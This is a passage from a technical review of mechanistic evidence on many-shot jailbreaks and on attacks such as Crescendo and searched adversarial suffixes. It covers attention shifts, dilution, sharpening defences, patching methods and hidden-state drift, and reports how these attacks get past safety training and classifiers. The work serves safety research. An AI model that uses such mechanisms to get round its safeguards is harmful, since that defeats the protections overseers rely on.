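However, the scores that Ma and colleagues plot are all below 0.6, lower than any value for even attention. Llama-3.1-8B evidently gives more of its attention to nearby text. The third column allows for this with a second calculation, also not from the literature. It makes each weight inversely proportional to distance, counting a token's own position as distance 1, and uses segments of 300 tokens. The scores stay below 0.6 and rise more slowly, gaining 0.15 between the second segment and the eighth but only 0.02 between the 24th and the 33rd. Real heads need not follow this rule, but a model that ignores content can produce both the shape and the approximate level of the measured curve. The curve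 alone is therefore not evidence that the model is responding to harmful compliance.

Attention sinks can also inflate the look-back score. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, regardless of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of all attention went there in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. Because the first token belongs to the first segment, the look-back score counts this as attention to earlier demonstrations. A sink of that size would raise every score from the second segment onward to about 0.8 or more. Scores below 0.6 mean that the 8B model has a smaller sink or that the analysis left out the first token. A smaller sink is plausible, since Barbero and colleagues found stronger sinks in larger models of the same family.

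Even a moderate sink distorts the score, because heads may copy little information from it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector, the part a head copies from, is much shorter than those of other tokens. Some of the measured attention to past demonstrations may therefore add almost nothing to the heads' output.

### A useful control context

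Ma and colleagues compare the standard attack only with altered versions of it, all of which contain harmful demonstrations. They include no benign control context, so they can't separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of a long series of questions and answers.

A good control would match the jailbreak prompt in number of segments, tokens per segment, speaker markers and target request, and differ only in the harmfulness of the demonstrations. The safe rewrites of harmful requests that Dai and Patel used would be a good starting point. The measure would then be the difference in look-back from the target request between the two prompts, averaged over many pairs. A second control could keep the harmful questions but have the assistant refuse them at similar length, to separate the effect of a harmful topic from the effect of harmful compliance.

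The comparison should also leave out the first token and report each head separately. Averaging over 1,024 heads can hide a large change in a few dozen of them.

### Attention moving away from the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, approached the question from the other end and measured how much attention the harmful request keeps. They read from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and added up each head's weights on the tokens of the request. They then divided this by the same head's total when the request stood alone:

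$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request inside the attack}}{\text{attention to the request on its own}}$$

A rate of 0.3 means that the request keeps 30% of its original share of attention, however large or small that share was. Falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and from 0.01 to 0.003 both give 0.3, although the first moves 35% of the head's attention to other text and the second moves only 0.7%.

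The clearest result comes from a different type of jailbreak, which adds a string of 60 tokens after the request and uses an automatic search to adjust it. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. The string stayed the same length throughout, so the changes to its content must have caused the fall.

Hu and colleagues report the same pattern for many-shot jailbreaking, but their evidence is weaker. Memory limits restricted them to eight demonstrations, which Ma and colleagues class as few-shot. To get prompts that ranged from failure to success, Hu and colleagues replaced all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the demonstrations' text with the letter "x". As the amount of real text in the prompt increased, the attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention.

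Replacing text with placeholders keeps the length about the same, but it also removes grammar, meaning and the question-and-answer format. Eight cooking recipes might also draw more attention than a page of x's. The experiment shows that something besides length affects attention to the request, but it doesn't show that harmful compliance is responsible.

### How length dilutes attention

Adding text to a prompt, even irrelevant text, can reduce attention to a request. *LaPA²* (2025), a study of controlling what models write, calls this attention dilution. If all attention scores come from the same distribution, a passage of $m$ tokens in a text of $n$ tokens gets an expected share of $m/n$. The share measured in the study fell at roughly that rate as the text grew. Under the $m/n$ rule, a 20-token request would get 1% of the attention in a 2,000-token prompt and 0.03% in a 64,000-token prompt.

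Text that matters to a head usually scores higher than its surroundings, which slows the dilution. If one token's score is higher than those of the other $n-1$ tokens by a gap $g$, its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

If one token's attention score is 10 higher than the others', which are all equal, that token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 69% among 10,000 and 18% among 100,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows more generally that if scores stay within fixed limits, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. One remedy, which *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines for document search, is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, so the gap widens as the text gets longer.

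*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) makes the kind of paired comparison that the many-shot studies lack, but it tests safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, rather than chat models. One set of texts contained a single unsafe passage in a growing amount of harmless Wikipedia text. The other repeated the unsafe passage to fill the same length. As the texts grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the detection rate fell from 76% to 25% in the first set, but only from 85% to 68% in the second.

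In all six classifiers examined internally, surrounding the unsafe passage with more Wikipedia text reduced attention to it by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, measured from the token where the classifier gives its verdict. When the passage filled the whole text, attention to it was higher at the greatest length than at the shortest. The drop therefore came from competition with other text rather than from length itself. The classifiers also resisted dilution fairly well, since the texts grew 128-fold and evenly spread attention would have reduced a fixed-length passage's share by about the same factor. The 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to it.

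A many-shot prompt can resemble either of these sets, depending on the model's task. If a classifier has to label the whole prompt, the harmful text runs throughout its input, as in the repeated passages. If a chat model has to answer or refuse the target request, that request is short and surrounded by much more text, so dilution could weaken the model's response to it.

Dilution can't fully explain the attack, though. Harmless demonstrations of the same length should dilute the request about as much as harmful ones, unless the heads score them differently. Yet in three of Dai and Patel's four models, compliance rose with the share of demonstrations that were harmful, even with the total held fixed. A smaller attention weight on the request also doesn't necessarily change what a layer computes. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer's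 matrices can cancel the contribution of irrelevant tokens.

### One effect or two

Attention leaving the request and attention moving to the demonstrations sound like two findings. They are closely tied, because the weights from any position sum to 1. At the last token of the prompt,

$$a_{\text{request}} + a_{\text{demonstrations}} + a_{\text{rest}} = 1$$

The rest of the prompt includes the attention sink, any system instructions and the markers around each turn. If its share of attention stays constant, any attention the request loses goes to the demonstrations, and the two findings describe the same change. They can differ only if that share changes, for example if attention moves from the request to the sink while the demonstrations gain none.

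The look-back score has the same built-in link. For the target request, $R_i$ is 1 minus the attention that the request's tokens give to one another, so a rise in look-back is by definition a fall in attention within the request. The results of Ma and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues therefore do not independently confirm each other. Neither study reports all three shares, but Chen and colleagues do for their classifiers. In most of those models, the share of the surrounding text rose and the share of the rest fell slightly, so the share that the passage lost went to the surrounding text.

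A single shift in the weights can still have two causes. A request token's weight is $e^{s}/Z$, where $s$ is its score and $Z$ is the total of the exponentiated scores. If $a$, $s$ and $Z$ are the values without demonstrations and $a'$, $s'$ and $Z'$ the values with them, then

$$\log a' - \log a = (s' - s) - (\log Z' - \log Z)$$

The first bracket is the change in the token's own score, and the second is the change in competition from the other tokens. In the earlier softmax example, the fourth token lowered the first one's weight only by adding competition. In a many-shot prompt both terms can change, because the demonstrations come before the request and can alter the hidden states from which the model computes the request's scores. A fall in $s$ would suggest that the demonstrations have changed how the head responds to the request, whereas a rise in $Z$ could come from any added text.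 Ma and colleagues and Hu and colleagues analyse only the weights, which combine the two changes.

### Sharpening attention as a defence

Hu and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift. Their defence divides the scores for every head's attention to the prompt by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the softmax. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

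Hu and colleagues tested the sharpening defence on four models, using prompts from four types of attack that had already succeeded. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 51%, with results for individual models between 28% and 75%. In ordinary use, a judge model preferred the sharpened models' answers to those of an older reference model 80.7% of the time, slightly less than the 83.2% without sharpening. The attacks included many-shot prompts, but Hu and colleagues give no separate figure for them.

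The starting success rate of 100% exaggerates the benefit of sharpening, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already succeeded. The models used their default settings, which normally include some randomness in word choice, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second attempt even without the defence. A second test avoids this problem by running the automatic search from scratch against the sharpened models. Average success fell from 42% without sharpening to 23% at the strongest setting, but this test covered only the attack that adds a string after the request.

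Even if sharpening does reduce attack success, that would not confirm that lost attention to the request causes jailbreaks. Sharpening increases attention to whichever tokens already have the highest scores, so it could restore attention to the request or shift even more of it to the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and suggest that the second could also stop an attack, because a model that attends too little to the request can't give a relevant harmful answer. Attention rates under sharpening would show which happened, but Hu and colleagues report these rates only for two other defences. For sharpening, they report only attack success and answer quality.

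Chen and colleagues sharpened attention in a small set of heads that already favoured unsafe text, which reduces the risk of strengthening the wrong tokens. This raised the detection rate for many-shot attacks from 74% to 80% across their six classifiers. To test the role of attention more directly, they multiplied those heads' attention to the unsafe passage by a factor of up to eight. Detection improved by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, so attention to the passage does affect the verdict. But hiding all the surrounding text improved detection by 22.5 points, so most of that text's harm to detection must come through other heads or by some route other than lost attention.

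## Whether an attention weight shows influence

An attention map explains an answer only if the tokens with large weights are also the ones that most affect the output. Researchers have debated this link since 2019, when two papers tested it on small text classifiers. Later work on language models has given more specific reasons to doubt it, and several of these are stronger for long, repetitive prompts.

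### The original experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state $h_t$ for each of its $T$ words. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model computes its prediction from the weighted sum:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

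Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient (how sensitive the prediction is to the word) and deletion (how much the prediction changes when the word is removed). They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they put about 69% of word pairs in the same order. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. On most datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other better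 than attention agreed with either.

If attention weights show influence, changing them should also change the prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the rest of the model alone, and the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where a few words probably settle the diagnosis.

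Part of this result follows from simple arithmetic. A yes-or-no prediction depends on one number, $\theta \cdot \sum \alpha_t h_t$, but an average IMDb review has 179 words, each with its own weight. If the prediction and the sum of the weights are fixed, the weights can still vary in 177 dimensions.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to this freedom in choosing alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, without requiring that a trained model be able to produce them.

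Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word the same weight. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. Those models hardly needed attention, so the existence of alternative weights there proves little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model from eight random starting points. For notes that did not indicate diabetes, the weights varied widely between training runs, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

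Next, they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving away from its weights $\alpha_b$, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The adversarial models had clearly different attention weights from the originals and classified about as well, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested they could.

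The last test asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without context, and made it combine the words using weights from various sources. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
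| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the adversarial ones did much worse on three of the four. One likely reason is that a BiLSTM's hidden states combine information from neighbouring words, so the adversarial model can put weight on "was" and still pick up information about "waste". A network that processes each word separately can't get information about "waste" that way.

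The reply therefore shows that trained weights carry information about which words matter. It does not refute the weak correlations or the finding that very different weights can produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether you want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects what produced the output. An account of why a jailbreak succeeded has to be faithful. Some later summaries credit the reply with more than it did. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes it as validating attention by removing heads, an experiment Wiegreffe and Pinter did not run.

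Other work falls between the two positions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, and that gradient-based rankings often do better. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversarial models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to get different weights. How freely weights can vary therefore seems to depend on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) adds that explanation methods often disagree with one another, so a weak correlation between attention and another method does not establish that attention is the one that is wrong.

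### Evidence from language models

The 2019 results may not carry over from BiLSTM classifiers to chat models. A BiLSTM classifier has one attention layer, which feeds directly into its output, while a chat model has dozens, each with many heads. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of the language models they tested. This raised attention to those tokens by 16% to 24% in the models they checked. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement in their use of context. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones.

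These are small models without chat training, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back. Changing every head at once could also let helpful and harmful effects cancel out. Chen and colleagues did improve detection when they strengthened attention to unsafe text only in selected heads of safety classifiers.

Dangal and Shakya also tested recall of one made-up fact among four. As the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, average attention at that distance fell sharply in both OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, yet recall rose from 36% to 84% in OPT and from 36% to 59% in Llama. This is evidence against using average attention to predict recall, although the spacing between the facts changed too. OPT's attention fell less with distance than Llama's and its recall was better, as one would predict from attention, but Dangal and Shakya base their argument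 on reading this comparison the opposite way.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructed a model not to produce a particular word. When the pressure to produce the word was greatest, the words "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word received 1.2% when it obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them.

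In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and again as poems. The model gave harmful answers to 10% of the prose versions and 47% of the poems. They summarised the attention for each prompt in 72 numbers and trained probes on them. The probes told poems from prose almost perfectly. They were much less accurate at predicting which requests within each format would succeed, though still better than chance. The attention patterns mainly reflected the form of the prompt, but the summary may have lost some information about success, because it kept only the largest weight any head gave each token and merged 33 of the 40 layers into one group. Still, many-shot prompts also have a distinctive form, so an unusual attention map may show only that the prompt is a long series of questions and answers.

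### Large weights with small effects

A head multiplies each attention weight by a transformed hidden state, $x_j W_V W_O$, before writing the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the last position of the prompt reads four tokens, hidden states have two entries, and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example.

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length of contribution | Change along refusal direction |
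|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.6 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Word in a demonstrated answer | 0.2 | (−1.8, −2.4) | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Word in the target request | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Question mark | 0.1 | (4, −3) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The first token has six times the attention weight of the word in the request but contributes about an eighth as much. The demonstrated answer pushes against refusal and the request pushes towards it, but the attention map doesn't show this difference. The question mark contributes a vector as long as the request's, but at right angles to the refusal direction.

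The first row is typical of an attention sink. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and reading from the first token changes little. Sinks can also badly distort averages. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements of Llama-3.2-1B, average attention to a token 95 positions back was 13% of its value at five positions back. At 100 positions back, it was 367% of that value, because the token at that distance was sometimes the first in the text.

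### Tokens that have absorbed other tokens

After the first layer, the hidden state at a token's position no longer represents that token alone. If attention moves information from a sentence to the full stop that ends it, later heads can get that information from the full stop. An attention map for a later layer would then show a large weight on the punctuation and almost none on the words that supplied the information. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in BiLSTMs.

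*AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, relies on earlier findings that tokens such as full stops gather information about a whole segment and pass it on. Averaged attention was a noisy guide to which text mattered, since some words of a malicious instruction got little weight. The monitor therefore looks for tokens with unusually high weight and keeps the surrounding text. Delimiters such as full stops are also called sinks, but they work differently from the first token, which carries little information. Deleting every high-weight token from the analysis would therefore discard useful evidence along with the distortion.

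Attention maps also leave out the feedforward networks, so two prompts can have the same attention weights and still lead to different answers. Dangal and Shakya cite work by Meng and colleagues that located a model's factual associations mainly in feedforward layers.

### What a long, repetitive prompt makes worse

Prompt length does not affect the omission of the feedforward layers or the loss of information from averaging over heads. If 10 of 1,024 heads each moved half of their attention to the demonstrations, the average attention to the demonstrations would rise by only about 0.005, whether the prompt had 100 tokens or 100,000.

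Repeated formatting makes mixing worse. A prompt with 256 demonstrations has at least 512 markers showing who is speaking, along with line breaks and closing punctuation. The model can gather information about the preceding text at each of these points, and later markers can read from earlier ones. Attention weight on a marker near the end could reflect the marker itself, the last answer, or a pattern built up over the whole prompt.

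Tiny weights are also hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 tokens in the demonstrations each get a weight of 0.00003. None would be visible on an attention map, but together they hold 30% of the head's attention. If their transformed vectors have length 1 and all point the same way, they add up to a vector of length 0.3. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.003. The same total attention can therefore have effects that differ a hundredfold. Hundreds of answers that all begin by complying might well produce vectors that point in similar directions, but we can't tell from the weights alone.

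A longer prompt also leaves more freedom to change attention weights without changing the output, which made the 2019 results possible. Each head in Llama-3.1-8B combines value vectors with 128 entries. Keeping the head's output and the sum of its weights unchanged imposes 129 conditions, so in a prompt of 10,000 tokens the weights can vary in at least 9,871 dimensions without affecting that output. *Order in the Court* lists a correction by Brunner and colleagues (2020) that removes this ineffective part of the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, since the model might never produce most of the alternative weights. But where demonstrations are nearly interchangeable, which one a head attends to may hardly matter, and the total weight on all of them is more informative than the weight on any one.

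### Weighting attention by what the head copies

The simplest improvement multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales. *Order in the Court* credits this idea to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020):

$$c_{i,j} = a_{i,j}\,\lVert x_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

This value-weighted attention gives the fourth column of the table above and removes most of the distortion from the first-token sink. It ignores direction, so text that supports refusal and text that opposes it still look alike. Replacing the length with a dot product fixes that:

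$$s_{i,j} = a_{i,j}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot \hat r$$

$\hat r$ is the refusal direction, and the last column shows the result. The signed scores can be added across tokens, so they also handle the 10,000 tiny weights correctly. But they depend on having the right direction, and they attribute to a delimiter everything it absorbed in earlier layers. They also measure only what the head writes directly, not how later layers use it.

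### Following influence through the layers

Path attribution deals with mixing by tracing influence back through earlier layers. Attention rollout, a common version, has three steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix of weights, $\bar A^{(l)}$.
2. Average that matrix with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the part of each hidden state that the layer carries forward unchanged.
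3. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers together.

$$\tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)}\cdots \tilde A^{(1)}$$

Suppose a line break puts 0.9 of its attention on a demonstrated answer in layer 1, and the last token puts 0.8 of its attention on the line break in layer 2. Neither map shows the last token attending to the answer, but rollout gives the answer a score of (0.9 / 2) × (0.8 / 2) = 0.18.

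Rollout still averages over heads and ignores the vectors they copy. It also overstates the influence of attention sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If every other token gave it 20% of its attention in each of 32 layers, rollout would assign it 97% of the final score. Rollout halves the 20% to account for the residual connection, so the other tokens keep 90% of their weight at each layer, and 0.9³² is about 0.03.

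A more exact method keeps the heads and their matrices separate. For a path from token $j$ through position $k$ to position $i$, the contribution is

$$a^{(2)}_{i,k}\;a^{(1)}_{k,j}\;x_j\,W^{(1)}_V W^{(1)}_O\,W^{(2)}_V W^{(2)}_O$$

The superscripts mark a head in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. This keeps both size and direction, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 4 × 10⁴⁸ possible routes, even before counting the positions in between. The formula also leaves out feedforward networks and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing an early token would change the later weights.

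Researchers often check attribution methods by deleting text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures how far the probability of the original answer falls as it removes the highest-ranked sentences. On two datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models, attribution graphs beat the five simpler methods they were built on in all 40 comparisons. Deletion is less suited to many-shot prompts, where removing one demonstration out of hundreds may change little even if the demonstrations together cause the harmful answer.

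### Swapping weights and values

Attention patching tests influence directly. It applies the activation patching described earlier separately to the weights and to the vectors a head copies. For a many-shot prompt and a control context matched token for token in length:

1. Run both prompts and record each head's attention weights and value vectors.
2. Choose a score $M$, such as the logit of a token that opens a refusal minus the logit of one that opens a compliant answer.
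3. Run the many-shot prompt again with one head's weights replaced by those from the control run, keeping its own value vectors.
4. Repeat with the value vectors replaced and the weights kept.

The effect of each swap is the share of the difference between the two prompts that it restores, a measure that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call counterfactual effect recovery:

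$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{many-shot}}}{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{many-shot}}}$$

Suppose $M$ is 4 for the control and −2 for the many-shot prompt. If swapping the weights raises $M$ to −0.5, recovery is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. If swapping the values raises $M$ to 2.5, recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. The demonstrations would then affect this head mainly through the values, and a map of its attention weights would miss most of the effect. The two recoveries need not add up to 1, because weights and values can interact.

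*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the value swap to check other attribution methods. It moves value vectors in a middle layer from a context that supports an answer into a matched context that does not, then tests whether a method ranks the moved evidence among its top five tokens. Barez and colleagues suggest a more general check, which is to correlate a method's importance scores with the measured effects of interventions. This resembles Jain and Wallace's first experiment, but intervention effects are a better standard of comparison than gradients. On many-shot prompts, this check would show directly whether heads that attend more to the demonstrations also change the answer more.

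Patching also has limits. Barez and colleagues warn that recovery becomes unstable when the two prompts have nearly the same score, and can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This instability would affect a model like GPT-OSS-20B, whose behaviour hardly changes with demonstrations. Combining weights from one prompt with values from another may also produce a state that neither prompt would. Other components can also make up for a changed one, which is called self-repair, so a low score for a single head doesn't show that attention to the demonstrations is unimportant. Testing groups of heads together reduces this problem, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

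## How hidden states move as demonstrations accumulate

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* provides the most direct evidence about hidden states in many-shot prompts. Its prompts put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request. For each prompt, the paper records the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and plots it on two axes fitted beforehand on single harmful and harmless prompts.

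In both models, the hidden states lay among the harmful prompts with one demonstration and formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side with 16. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations fell in order between the two. The paper attributes this activation drift to a temporary equivalent of fine-tuning on harmful data, and bases a defence on that idea.

The paper also describes the drift as "near-linear" and concludes that every demonstration adds a small, consistent shift. The order of the clusters doesn't establish this, because the number of demonstrations doubles from each cluster to the next. If every demonstration added the same shift, the move from 8 to 16 would be eight times as long as the move from 1 to 2. The two moves would be equally long if each doubling added the same shift, which would better match the diminishing returns seen in behaviour.

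A hidden state that crosses to the harmless side also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. With 32 demonstrations, twice as many as in the last cluster, most attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still failed. The paper gives the success rate as 22% in some places and 39.5% in others, and once assigns the higher figure to 256 demonstrations. Some of the failures may have been vague answers rather than refusals, and the plotted requests may differ from those used to measure success, but the low success rate still fits poorly with the plotted hidden states.

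### How the projection is made

The two axes come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the last token's hidden state, at one layer, for a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 entries.
2. Compute the average of these hidden states, $\bar h$, and subtract it from each of them.
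3. Find the unit vector $v_1$ along which the results vary most, then the unit vector $v_2$, at right angles to $v_1$, that captures most of the remaining variation.
4. Take the hidden state $h$ of a many-shot prompt and compute its coordinates with the same average and the same two vectors:

$$z_1 = (h - \bar h)\cdot v_1, \qquad z_2 = (h - \bar h)\cdot v_2$$

Fixed axes make the clusters comparable, since adding demonstrations doesn't change the directions being plotted. They also limit the plot to kinds of variation already present among the single prompts.

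PCA ignores the labels on the prompts. Its first axis separates harmful prompts from harmless ones only if harm is the largest difference between them. If the harmful prompts were also shorter, or more often phrased as commands, the axis would partly measure length or phrasing. The paper says the axes often align with the model's internal direction for safety but reports no measurement of that alignment. The difference between the mean hidden states of the two groups, which uses the labels, would be a more direct choice.

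### What two axes leave out

Two axes out of 4,096 can miss most of what changes. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first two axes captured only 6.7% of the variance in a similar analysis of Llama-3-8B. That analysis covers every token of many answers, so the share could well be higher for the last tokens of prompts. The drift paper doesn't report the share of variance its plot captures, which layer the plot shows, or how many requests it includes.

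A point can look close to a cluster on the plot but be far from it in the full space. Suppose hidden states had three entries and the plot showed only the first two. If harmless prompts averaged (0, 0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0, 0), a many-shot prompt at (1, 0, 9) would appear at (1, 0), much nearer the harmless average. In the full space it would resemble neither kind of prompt, because it would be 9.1 from the harmless average and 9.5 from the harmful one, while the two averages are only 4 apart.

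The distance from the plane of the plot, $d$, is easy to compute:

$$d^2 = \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2 - z_1^2 - z_2^2$$

If $d$ grew with every demonstration until it far exceeded the values for single prompts, the position on the plot would mean little.

### Separating harmful content from length and format

Each added demonstration adds another example of harmful compliance, but also more text, another pair of speaker markers and another instance of the same layout. The layout was unusually uniform here because the researchers made every demonstrated question open with the same words and every answer a bulleted list. They included no control context of matched length, so any of these changes could have caused some of the drift. The drift is unlikely to come from the model breaking down near its maximum context length, since a prompt with 16 demonstrations probably had only a few thousand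 tokens.

The matched contexts suggested for attention measurements, together with a fourth condition that uses plain text of the same length, would separate these causes. The last column of the table gives invented results, measured as movement towards the harmless side.

| Text before the request | What it contains | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | Length only | 1 |
| Harmless questions, answered | Length, chat format and helpful answers | 3 |
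| Harmful questions, refused | Length, chat format, harmful topics and refusals | 0 |
| Harmful questions, answered | Length, chat format, harmful topics and compliance | 4 |

With these numbers, three-quarters of the drift would occur without any harmful content. The last two rows use the same questions, so the difference of 4 between them would come from the assistant's responses. The hidden state would then mostly reflect a run of answered questions, whatever their topic.

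Dai and Patel found that adding harmless demonstrations to harmful ones made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to comply. If the drift in hidden states determines whether the model complies, the added harmless demonstrations should move the request back towards the harmful side of the plot. If they move it further towards the harmless side while compliance falls, the plot measures something other than readiness to comply.

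The closest evidence on length comes from a study of other concepts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which an assistant claimed to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. After these conversations, false answers to questions on the conversation's topic scored as more factual than true ones, while the separation for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

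Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The researchers asked another model for a ten-page story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the story barely changed how Gemma represented answers to questions about its subject. Length alone therefore doesn't reverse a direction of this kind, although the study used few conversations and didn't match the stories to them in length. Conversations produced similar changes whether Gemma or another source had written the assistant's side, which matters for many-shot jailbreaks because the attacker invents the demonstrated answers.

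### The same answer after more conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that begins with innocuous questions and escalates over several turns, building on the model's own replies. They kept the answer fixed and changed what came before it. Their two models were the ordinary Llama-3-8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training that changes the hidden states for harmful text so much that the model can't continue it normally.

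The final harmful answer from each of five successful attacks was fed back into the model after one, two or more of the most recent turns. A probe classified the hidden state of every token in the answer as harmful or harmless. The answer's words never changed, so any difference in classification came from the context.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and it classified at least 99.7% of held-out tokens correctly. That score may be inflated, since they seem to have split the data by token, which would put parts of the same answer in both the training and test sets. As they restored more of the conversation, the probe generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first extra turn. The harmful share rose again when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same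 content.

Two variations tested which part of the conversation mattered. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some attacks and made little difference in others. Presenting the whole conversation as a single user message, without markers for the assistant's turns, gave nearly the same result as the original. Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed with invented markers, so many-shot attacks seem to depend more on the markers. Crescendo may work through how the conversation frames a topic, while many-shot jailbreaking may work because the model treats the demonstrated answers as its own.

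Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo succeeds because no single turn contains openly harmful context, which keeps the hidden states in a harmless region. That explanation can't apply to a many-shot prompt, which is full of openly harmful text, yet the hidden states moved towards the harmless side in both studies. Both attacks involve a growing context, and neither study tested whether an unrelated, harmless conversation of the same length would produce the same shift. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

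The study shows that hidden-state methods fitted on single exchanges can fail in conversations. In automated tests, Crescendo succeeded 54% of the time against the model hardened with circuit breakers. In earlier tests of the same model, various single-turn attacks succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

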